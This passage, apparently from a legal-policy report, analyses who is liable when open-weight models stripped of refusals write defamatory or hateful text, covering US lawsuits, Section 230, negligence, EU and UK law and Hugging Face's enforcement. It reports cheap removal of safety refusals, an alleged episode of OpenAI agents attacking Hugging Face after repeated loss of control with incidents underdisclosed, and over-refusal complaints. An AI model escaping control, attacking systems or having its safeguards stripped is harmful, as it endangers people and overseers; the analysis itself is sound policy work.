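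- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not made the request for a retraction that Georgia requires before punitive damages.

Goldman thinks the suit was too weak to offer much guidance. The suit also did not settle whether a developer counts as publishing what its model writes. The ruling on fault would help the developer in Ms Tarrowby's case. The ruling on what a reader would believe would help less, because the parents saw an ordinary news item with no warning and no sign that a model had written it.

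#### The suits against Google and Meta

Two judges have since allowed suits against Google to go forward. James Keene, a former FBI informant, alleges that Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) said he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim.

Google relied on Walters, but according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the judge thought that someone doing an ordinary search expects facts, unlike a journalist who knowingly uses an unreliable chatbot. In September 2026 the judge let Keene proceed over three of the four summaries. Keene says he complained to Google three times. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false summaries kept appearing until late September, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. If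 he proves that, he will have evidence that Google knew of these particular errors.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over false claims, including accusations of sexual assault. In the complaint, parts of which are reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he alleges that Google's AI led a stranger to believe he had joined the riot. Walters had no comparable evidence that a reader was deceived.

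In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. She would not yet rule out his theory that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him, though he said he had learned this from the chatbot (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence. The ruling is also only a modest victory for Starbuck, because Delaware's rules for this early stage are unusually permissive, according to Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

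Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove those losses, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

#### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

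In October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that the company's open-weight model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and supplied links that did not support it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try its models, and said it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions.

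Her letter was a political complaint, not a lawsuit, and concerned Gemma as Google released it. Press reports of Starbuck's complaint also trace some of the false statements about him to Gemma, without suggesting that an outsider had changed the model.

| Case | System | Altered by an outsider? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT | No | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
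| Wolf River Electric v. Google | AI Overviews | No | No ruling on liability by the end of 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Meta's chatbot | No | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Google's AI systems | No | Dismissal refused, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | AI Overviews | No | Partly allowed to proceed, September 2026; complaint amended in October |
| Blackburn's complaint | Gemma | No | A letter, not a lawsuit |

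### The open question of Section 230

Section 230 prevents courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a platform is not normally liable for its users' posts. Section 230 does not protect anyone from liability for content they helped create.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues that Section 230 probably does not cover AI output, because the company's program composes the text itself (*Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Jess Miers, a lawyer who supports broad protection, argues that models derive their output from other people's writing and prompts.

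Henderson and colleagues think a developer's liability may depend on how the system is designed. A program that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, which courts have protected, while a model that writes new sentences is much less likely to be protected. They also think a host that runs somebody else's model is probably protected even if the model's creator is not.

A modified copy running offline on a laptop may not be an interactive computer service, in which case Section 230 would not protect its developer, although Henderson and colleagues note that a trivial online function, such as checking the time, might make it one. The man with the grudge supplied the accusation, so the developer could say that the information came from him. But the developer would need this protection only if a court first decided that it had published the accusation.

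Nobody might be liable if a court treated the model's words as neither the company's nor the user's, because both could then claim protection. Reason quotes Volokh's warning that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". That risk is smaller for Ms Tarrowby, because the man who posted the accusation had also invented it.

Even a developer with a good Section 230 defence may now face a longer lawsuit. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the statute is only a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. *Section 230*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Beadon on the news site Techdirt, criticises the ruling because the law's main value was ending bad cases early.

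### Whether the developer was negligent

A negligence claim would not require Ms Tarrowby to prove that the developer published the accusation. She would argue that it had a duty to take reasonable care with the weights, failed to do so, and thereby harmed her. American judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

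B < P × L,

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that $50,000 of access controls would have reduced the chance of a leak by two percentage points, and that a leak would do $10 million of harm in total. The precaution was worth 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000, so leaving it out was careless.

#### Causation and duty

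Ms Tarrowby must show that the developer's carelessness caused her own injury, not just that the developer was careless towards the public. Suppose that people use copies of the model to post 1,000 false accusations, and that they would have posted 980 of them anyway, with another model or in their own words. The developer's carelessness caused the other 20. Without evidence about her case, the chance that the accusation against her was one of those 20 is 2%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

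Although those numbers are invented, her difficulty is real. The man needed only a few plausible sentences, which he could probably have got from an unmodified model or written himself. A developer is more exposed to liability when its model provides something hard to get elsewhere, such as expert help with a weapon.

Other people's wrongdoing is a further obstacle to holding a developer liable. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned that courts might find that a malicious user's acts, or alterations to the model, broke the chain of causation. Henderson and colleagues also think that the more a third party changes a system, for example by fine-tuning it, the more sense it makes to hold that party liable instead. They see somewhat more room for a claim that the developer should have taken better precautions against such changes.

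A developer could be liable for what a modified copy writes because another person's wrongdoing does not always excuse a careless defendant. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglary, since locks are meant to prevent burglary. Similarly, preventing misuse by outsiders is a main reason to guard a model's weights. Developers could hardly call it unforeseeable that someone would train a model to stop refusing requests after researchers showed in 2023 how cheap this was.

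However, foreseeability alone does not create a duty. American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from other people's wrongdoing, and Arnold notes that companies' obligations to secure their models are unclear.

#### Theft, leaks and publication

A developer that secured its weights well but lost them to an intruder has the best defence. Ms Tarrowby might lose even if the developer's security was poor. Courts in most states have refused to hold car owners liable for accidents caused by thieves, even when the owner left the keys in the car, unless there was special reason to expect the accident.

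A careless leak is worse for the developer because the developer chose who received the weights and what controls applied to them. After the LLaMA leak, for example, two senators accused Meta of failing to foresee that the model would spread. But the leaker, the modifier and the man with the grudge all acted after this kind of mistake and before Ms Tarrowby's injury.

A developer that deliberately publishes its weights has no thief or leaker to blame, and it knows that strangers will be able to retrain the model, so misuse is most foreseeable in this case. However, the developer can argue that publishing was reasonable because researchers and businesses benefit from open weights, whereas a careless leak is harder to justify. It can also argue that publishing weights is protected speech. American courts have sometimes protected source code as speech, but whether that protection extends to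 weights is unsettled.

#### Free-speech limits and the RAND study

Ms Tarrowby could not avoid the constitutional limits on defamation claims simply by calling her claim negligence. The Supreme Court followed similar reasoning in 1988 when it applied the actual-malice rule to a public figure's claim for emotional distress. Ms Tarrowby has a lower standard to meet because she is a private person, but a court would still be wary of making a developer pay damages for speech without proof of fault.

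Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*. Liability is still possible under that view, since newspapers can be sued for libel. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that users may have a right to receive what a model writes, which could make it harder to hold developers liable under a range of laws.

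RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 study by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers face a significant risk of liability, including for other people's misuse, if they take inadequate precautions when they develop, store, test or deploy a model. It also predicts considerable uncertainty about liability for misuse, and says that states may reach very different answers. The study is about large-scale harm, so its conclusions apply less well to the defamation of one teacher than to an attack on a power grid.

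Ramakrishnan has since argued that liability after the event is not enough to govern the most advanced AI, partly because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. OpenAI acted responsibly when it tested gpt-oss without its refusals before publishing it, but a plaintiff could now use the results to show that the company knew the refusals could be removed.

### California's suit as a test of foreseeability

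On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a security evaluation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform for roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

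Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A company spokesman told Boone that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations remain unproven.

If California wins, plaintiffs in other cases will probably cite the ruling to show that a developer's own test results can make a later harm foreseeable. The ruling would still be of limited help to Ms Tarrowby, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, on models nobody else had altered, and no outside wrongdoer came between the company and the attack. The harm was also a break-in rather than a statement about a person, so most of the free-speech difficulties do not arise.

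California is also making different legal claims. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. It does not have to prove each element of an injured person's negligence claim. One teacher's reputation is not a right that the community shares, so she could not easily sue for public nuisance.

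A state might try the same approach against a developer whose published model had caused widespread harm. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing of its dangers, even though the paint had left their control long before. The case against a developer that had merely published a model with safety training would be weaker. It would be stronger if the developer had advertised the model for abuse or, under the law on deceptive practices, had falsely promised that nobody could remove the model's refusals.

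### Whether the model was a defective product

Product liability focuses on the product's defects rather than the maker's conduct. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) considers this one of the most promising approaches to AI harm because a developer's practices are often hard to see from outside. Ms Tarrowby would argue that refusals anyone can cheaply remove are a defective safety feature.

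The closest comparison may be a factory machine with its guard removed. In a New York case from 1980, a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The manufacturer knew that customers were altering the gates, but the state's highest court held that it was not liable for a design defect because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. In 1998 the same court said that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. A warning would not have protected Ms Tarrowby, since the man wanted a model without refusals.

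Other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable for an alteration it could foresee. In those states, Ms Tarrowby would usually have to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. She would struggle, because none of the seven published defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood full-strength retraining. Keeping the weights private would have been safer, but a court might see that as a different kind of product rather than a safer design for the same one.

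The alteration must also have contributed to the injury. If the original model would have invented the same conviction in reply to an honest question, removing its refusals made no relevant difference. The developer would then lose much of its defence, and Ms Tarrowby would have a better argument that the product was unreliable from the start.

She would still face two problems unrelated to alteration. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, but her injury is to her reputation. Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. Henderson and colleagues cite a 1991 decision that a publisher was not liable for an encyclopedia that wrongly presented a deadly mushroom as edible. They give only one exception, aeronautical charts.

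That reluctance may be weakening for chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In November 2026 a product suit against Google, over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini on a school laptop, moved to federal court in California (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Both cases concern personal injury and services that a company ran. EU legislation, by contrast, establishes that software can be a product.

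The table gives a rough assessment of Ms Tarrowby's three claims against the developer. It assumes that the man invented the accusation.

| How the weights got out | Developer published the accusation | Developer was negligent | Model was defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft despite good security | Very weak | Very weak; the developer took care | Very weak; the developer never supplied the model |
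| Careless leak | Very weak | Weak; carelessness may be provable, but causation is difficult | Weak; the developer supplied it only to chosen users |
| Deliberate publication | Very weak | Weak; misuse is foreseeable, but publication may be reasonable | Weak; alteration, the kind of harm and free speech all count against it |

Arnold suggested that Congress consider holding developers liable for malicious use of both stolen and published weights, whether or not they had been careless. He pointed out that penalising only leaks could encourage developers to publish their weights, since published weights cannot be stolen. He also suggested exempting smaller open-source developers. Henderson and colleagues oppose blanket immunity, but worry that very broad liability would push companies towards models that avoid saying anything about real people.

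### Hateful text in the US and Germany

Suppose the man had instead used the model to write a tirade against Ms Tarrowby's religion. In the US he could usually post it lawfully. The First Amendment protects even vile statements about a race or religion unless they fall within a narrow exception, such as a genuine threat or incitement to imminent violence. Defamation law would rarely help her, because a statement about millions of people does not identify any one of them. Since the user has normally done nothing unlawful, there is usually no wrong for which the developer could share liability.

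In Germany the same tirade could be a crime. Section 130 of the criminal code prohibits inciting hatred against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups in a way that could disturb public peace, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. It also covers certain public denials of the Holocaust. Producing some kinds of hateful material in order to distribute it can also be an offence, so the user may break the law before posting anything.

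The developer is unlikely to be criminally liable in Germany for what a modified copy writes. Helping someone commit an offence there requires intent, which publishing a general-purpose model would rarely show. Someone who retrained a model to deny the Holocaust, and gave it to people who planned to post the results, would face a much greater risk of liability.

German law also does more to help people who are falsely accused. Under one of its criminal defamation offences, a person who spreads a damaging factual claim about somebody can be guilty if the claim cannot be proved true. Mr Pennefold's accuser could therefore be convicted if the club's accounts were too incomplete or unclear to prove the accusation.

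*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly responsible in June 2026 for false statements in its AI Overviews. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results. Security Management reports that the court also denied the statements free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them, and that Google planned to appeal. Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026) notes that this was a first-instance decision. The ruling depends on Google having generated the summaries and shown them to the public, but a developer does neither when a stranger alters its model and runs it at home.

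## Duties that statutes and hosting rules place on developers, modifiers and hosts

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The EU has detailed rules for developers of language models, but they place almost no duties on someone who only removes a model's refusals. EU and UK platform law applies once somebody posts the text. The United States has no comparable federal rules for either stage, which leaves much to the rules of hosts such as Hugging Face.

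### The EU AI Act and its exemption for open models

The AI Act sets duties for anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. That amount of computation is typical for training a model with about one billion weights.

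The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before then. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm Steptoe notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The text now in force, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a developer to:

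- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a model to refuse anything.

Developers of open models don't have to meet the first two duties or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, offer the model free of charge, and license it so that people can use, change and redistribute it. Under the Commission's strict reading, a licence limited to non-commercial research, like LLaMA's in 2023, does not qualify. Neither does one that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Llama 2's did for services with more than 700 million monthly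 users. A licence may still prohibit especially dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them against misuse, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission considers theft of the weights a serious incident. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a recall, though that would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

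Many models that write fluent abuse fall well below this threshold. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly an eighteenth of the threshold. Even if the Act had applied in 2023, the duties to secure weights and report their theft would not have covered the LLaMA leak unless the Commission had designated the model.

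### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Take a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The original training took

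6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations,

which is 500,000 times less. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the modifier would have to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer, or five trillion tokens.

| Change to the model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
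|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights directly, without training | Almost none | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0002% |
| Fine-tuning on one billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| Further base training on four trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 80% |

The last row is about what the Apertus team did to produce version 1.5 of its smaller model. An outsider who did the same would still fall short of the threshold.

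A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model uses a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, this figure is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 70,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning on 10 million tokens.

A person who only removes refusals is therefore very unlikely to become a provider. The Commission chose to measure the amount of computing because it is fairly easy to estimate, and because the Commission expects training that reaches the threshold to change a model significantly. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to what a model can do but a poor guide to what it will refuse. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

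A regulator could still argue that some people who remove refusals are providers. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a very powerful model's refusals might significantly change its systemic risk. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

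Even if the regulator won, the effect on hateful or defamatory text would probably be small. The modifier of an ordinary model would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the new training data. A modifier who released the result under a suitable open licence could skip the documentation. Only a modifier of a model with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce the risks.

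The man who used a modified model at home to invent Ms Tarrowby's conviction has no duties under the AI Act as a user. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

Professional users must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The duty can apply to people outside the EU whose output reaches the EU, so it probably covers CopyCop's French articles, but a covert influence operation is unlikely to label its work.

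EU legislators have gone much further on sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans the supply of AI systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, with no exemption for open-source systems. Developers must consider how users might get round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Removing a model's refusals can take only a few minutes, so it is unclear whether that counts as a significant modification.

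The Act has no similar ban for hateful or defamatory text.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the recitals on Lexaris, a site that collects legislation, software is a product and AI developers count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. A model could therefore be a defective product even though a false news item it wrote would not be one.

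The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a modified model without charge is probably exempt. It is less clear whether a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is exempt. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. A business that builds an open model into a product it sells can be liable for the product even if the model's developer is exempt.

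Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard. Removing a model's refusals could qualify even if it required no training, because the test depends on risk rather than the amount of computing used.

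A careful developer may test a copy of its model with the refusals removed before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Because a change must be unforeseen to count as a substantial modification, a company that later sold a similar copy could point to that test and argue that its modification was not substantial.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover harm to reputation, so Ms Tarrowby could not use it to claim for her lost standing at the school. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, the directive would cover that kind of damage. She would still have to prove that a defect in the model caused her illness, and the man's decision to lie is a more obvious cause.

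### Illegal posts under EU and UK law

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to services that store other people's content, including social networks and web hosts. It leaves other EU law and the laws of member states to define what is illegal, including hate speech and defamation. A service is generally not liable for a user's illegal post if it does not know about the post, or if it acts quickly after learning of it. The service must give people a way to report such posts, but member states cannot require it to monitor everything its users publish.

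A report gives a hosting service knowledge of illegal content only if a careful service could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Obvious incitement to hatred is therefore easier to get removed than a politely worded accusation. Merely complaining that the post about Mr Pennefold is false would probably not be enough. Ms Tarrowby is in a better position if she can send an official document showing she has no convictions.

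The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply regardless of how a user produced a post.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that carry users' posts to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. For the most serious offences, which include stirring up racial or religious hatred, services must try to prevent users from encountering the content. They must remove illegal content quickly when they learn of it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

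The Act defines illegal content in terms of crimes, and defamation in England is a civil wrong, so a service has no duty under the Act to remove a post just because it is defamatory. However, the Act also created an offence of sending a message that the sender knows is false, intending to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. The man with the grudge could be guilty of this if he expected Ms Tarrowby to see the post and meant to distress her. The offence would not cover someone who repeated his lie believing it was true.

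Under English defamation law, a website operator has a defence against claims over users' posts, but can lose it if a victim who cannot identify the author complains and the operator fails to respond properly.

It is less clear how platform law applies to a host of model weights. A file of weights is not itself a hateful post, and most modified models have lawful uses, so the host may have nothing illegal to remove even though some of its users will use the file to write illegal text.

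### The US position after the June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of the most advanced AI models. The order encourages developers to give the government early access to these models but does not require them to, and it expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government was to design a voluntary review by 1 August. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

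In September, Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported that the voluntary review framework exempts all open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Even if the review covered these models, it would do little about hateful or defamatory text, because its purpose is to find national security risks.

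In late April, NCITE demonstrated several modified models to members of the House. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that their ready availability was frightening, according to the public-radio station WYSU (2026). He was worried about manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, among other things. The order that followed in June put no duties on people who modify models.

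States including New York and California have passed laws on advanced models. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Federal law requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but has no such rule for hateful or defamatory text.

### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

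Hugging Face's content policy restricts hate speech, harassment and demeaning content, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy also prohibits unlawful and defamatory content. The company can remove a model or suspend an account, and uploaders can challenge its decisions by email.

It is hard to decide when a model breaks these rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, examined the same problem for computer attacks. The policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals may not have been designed for either. By the same reasoning, GPT-4chan was fairly easy to classify because Kilcher had trained it to imitate a hateful forum, while a general model that has only lost its refusals is harder.

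Hugging Face has enforced its policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The modified version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had other models on the site that did not refuse requests, including another version of GLM-5.3. Models from other uploaders that openly advertised hacking abilities also remained. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

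Hugging Face's record on image models is also poor. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded the models there after another site banned them. A year later, the research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude pictures without anyone trying to bypass safeguards. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that regulators in the EU and UK have taken an interest. These findings concern pictures and the hacking cases concern code, so neither shows how the company treats models trained to write hateful text. But they suggest that a written ban is weak evidence of what the site removes.

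### A company that sells access

Some companies run modified models for paying customers. Gizmodo describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that advertises AI that doesn't refuse requests. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 whose weights it had edited to remove refusals. It aims the service at developers who test security systems and are frustrated by other models' refusals.

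A spokesperson for the company said its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Gizmodo mentions no similar limit for hateful text or false accusations, but the company could add one because it runs the model itself.

The company would probably not become a general-purpose model provider in the EU, because editing weights uses so little computing. If it sells there, the Product Liability Directive is more likely to affect it, because the company charges for the service and has changed the product's behaviour. But the directive would not help someone who had suffered only reputational damage.

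Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research organisation, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. His concern makes most sense for hacking, where GLM-5.3 has skills that most people lack. Anthropic found that the model turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts.

### The case for keeping these models available

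Researchers need models without refusals to find out what a published model could do if someone misused it. The Apertus team and OpenAI made such versions of their own models before releasing them. They had the skill and computing power to do this themselves, but a small university group or charity may not.

People who build moderation tools also need examples of the text they want to detect. Shen and colleagues had to get around models' refusals to collect some of their hateful samples, which would have been easier with a model that complied. However, the winners of the German competition on criminal tweets generated their artificial examples with a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, so moderation work does not always require a modified model.

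Gil (2026) reported in *Hugging Face* that the company used AI to detect and analyse the July attack on its systems. Defenders have to examine malicious code, so a model that refuses to discuss it is of little use to them. That is a good reason to give defenders, though not necessarily everyone, models with fewer refusals.

Over-refusal affects far more people. The finished Apertus model declined most borderline test prompts, many of them innocent. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. A historian who studies propaganda could have similar trouble. Developers could reduce the problem by training models to refuse more selectively, but users can't control whether or when developers do this.

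Others object to letting a few companies decide what a model will discuss. The developer of one popular program for removing refusals calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues more broadly that open development spreads power among more people, but admits that it leaves less control over risk. This is a strong argument for open weights, because they let users adjust a model to suit their own needs and laws. It is a weaker argument for hosting every modified copy, since a host can remove some copies without stopping anyone from making their own.

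Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts the usual objection to restrictions, which is that determined people can remove a model's refusals themselves. But he thinks a large site offering the altered model to everyone is different from one criminal making it. That difference could matter a lot for computer attacks but probably matters less for hateful or defamatory text.

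Hosts could keep the models available but check who downloads them. One of the remaining GLM-5.3 copies already requires users to accept conditions first, but this does little to stop someone with bad intentions. Proper vetting would stop more people, but it takes work and would not rule out a leak like LLaMA's.
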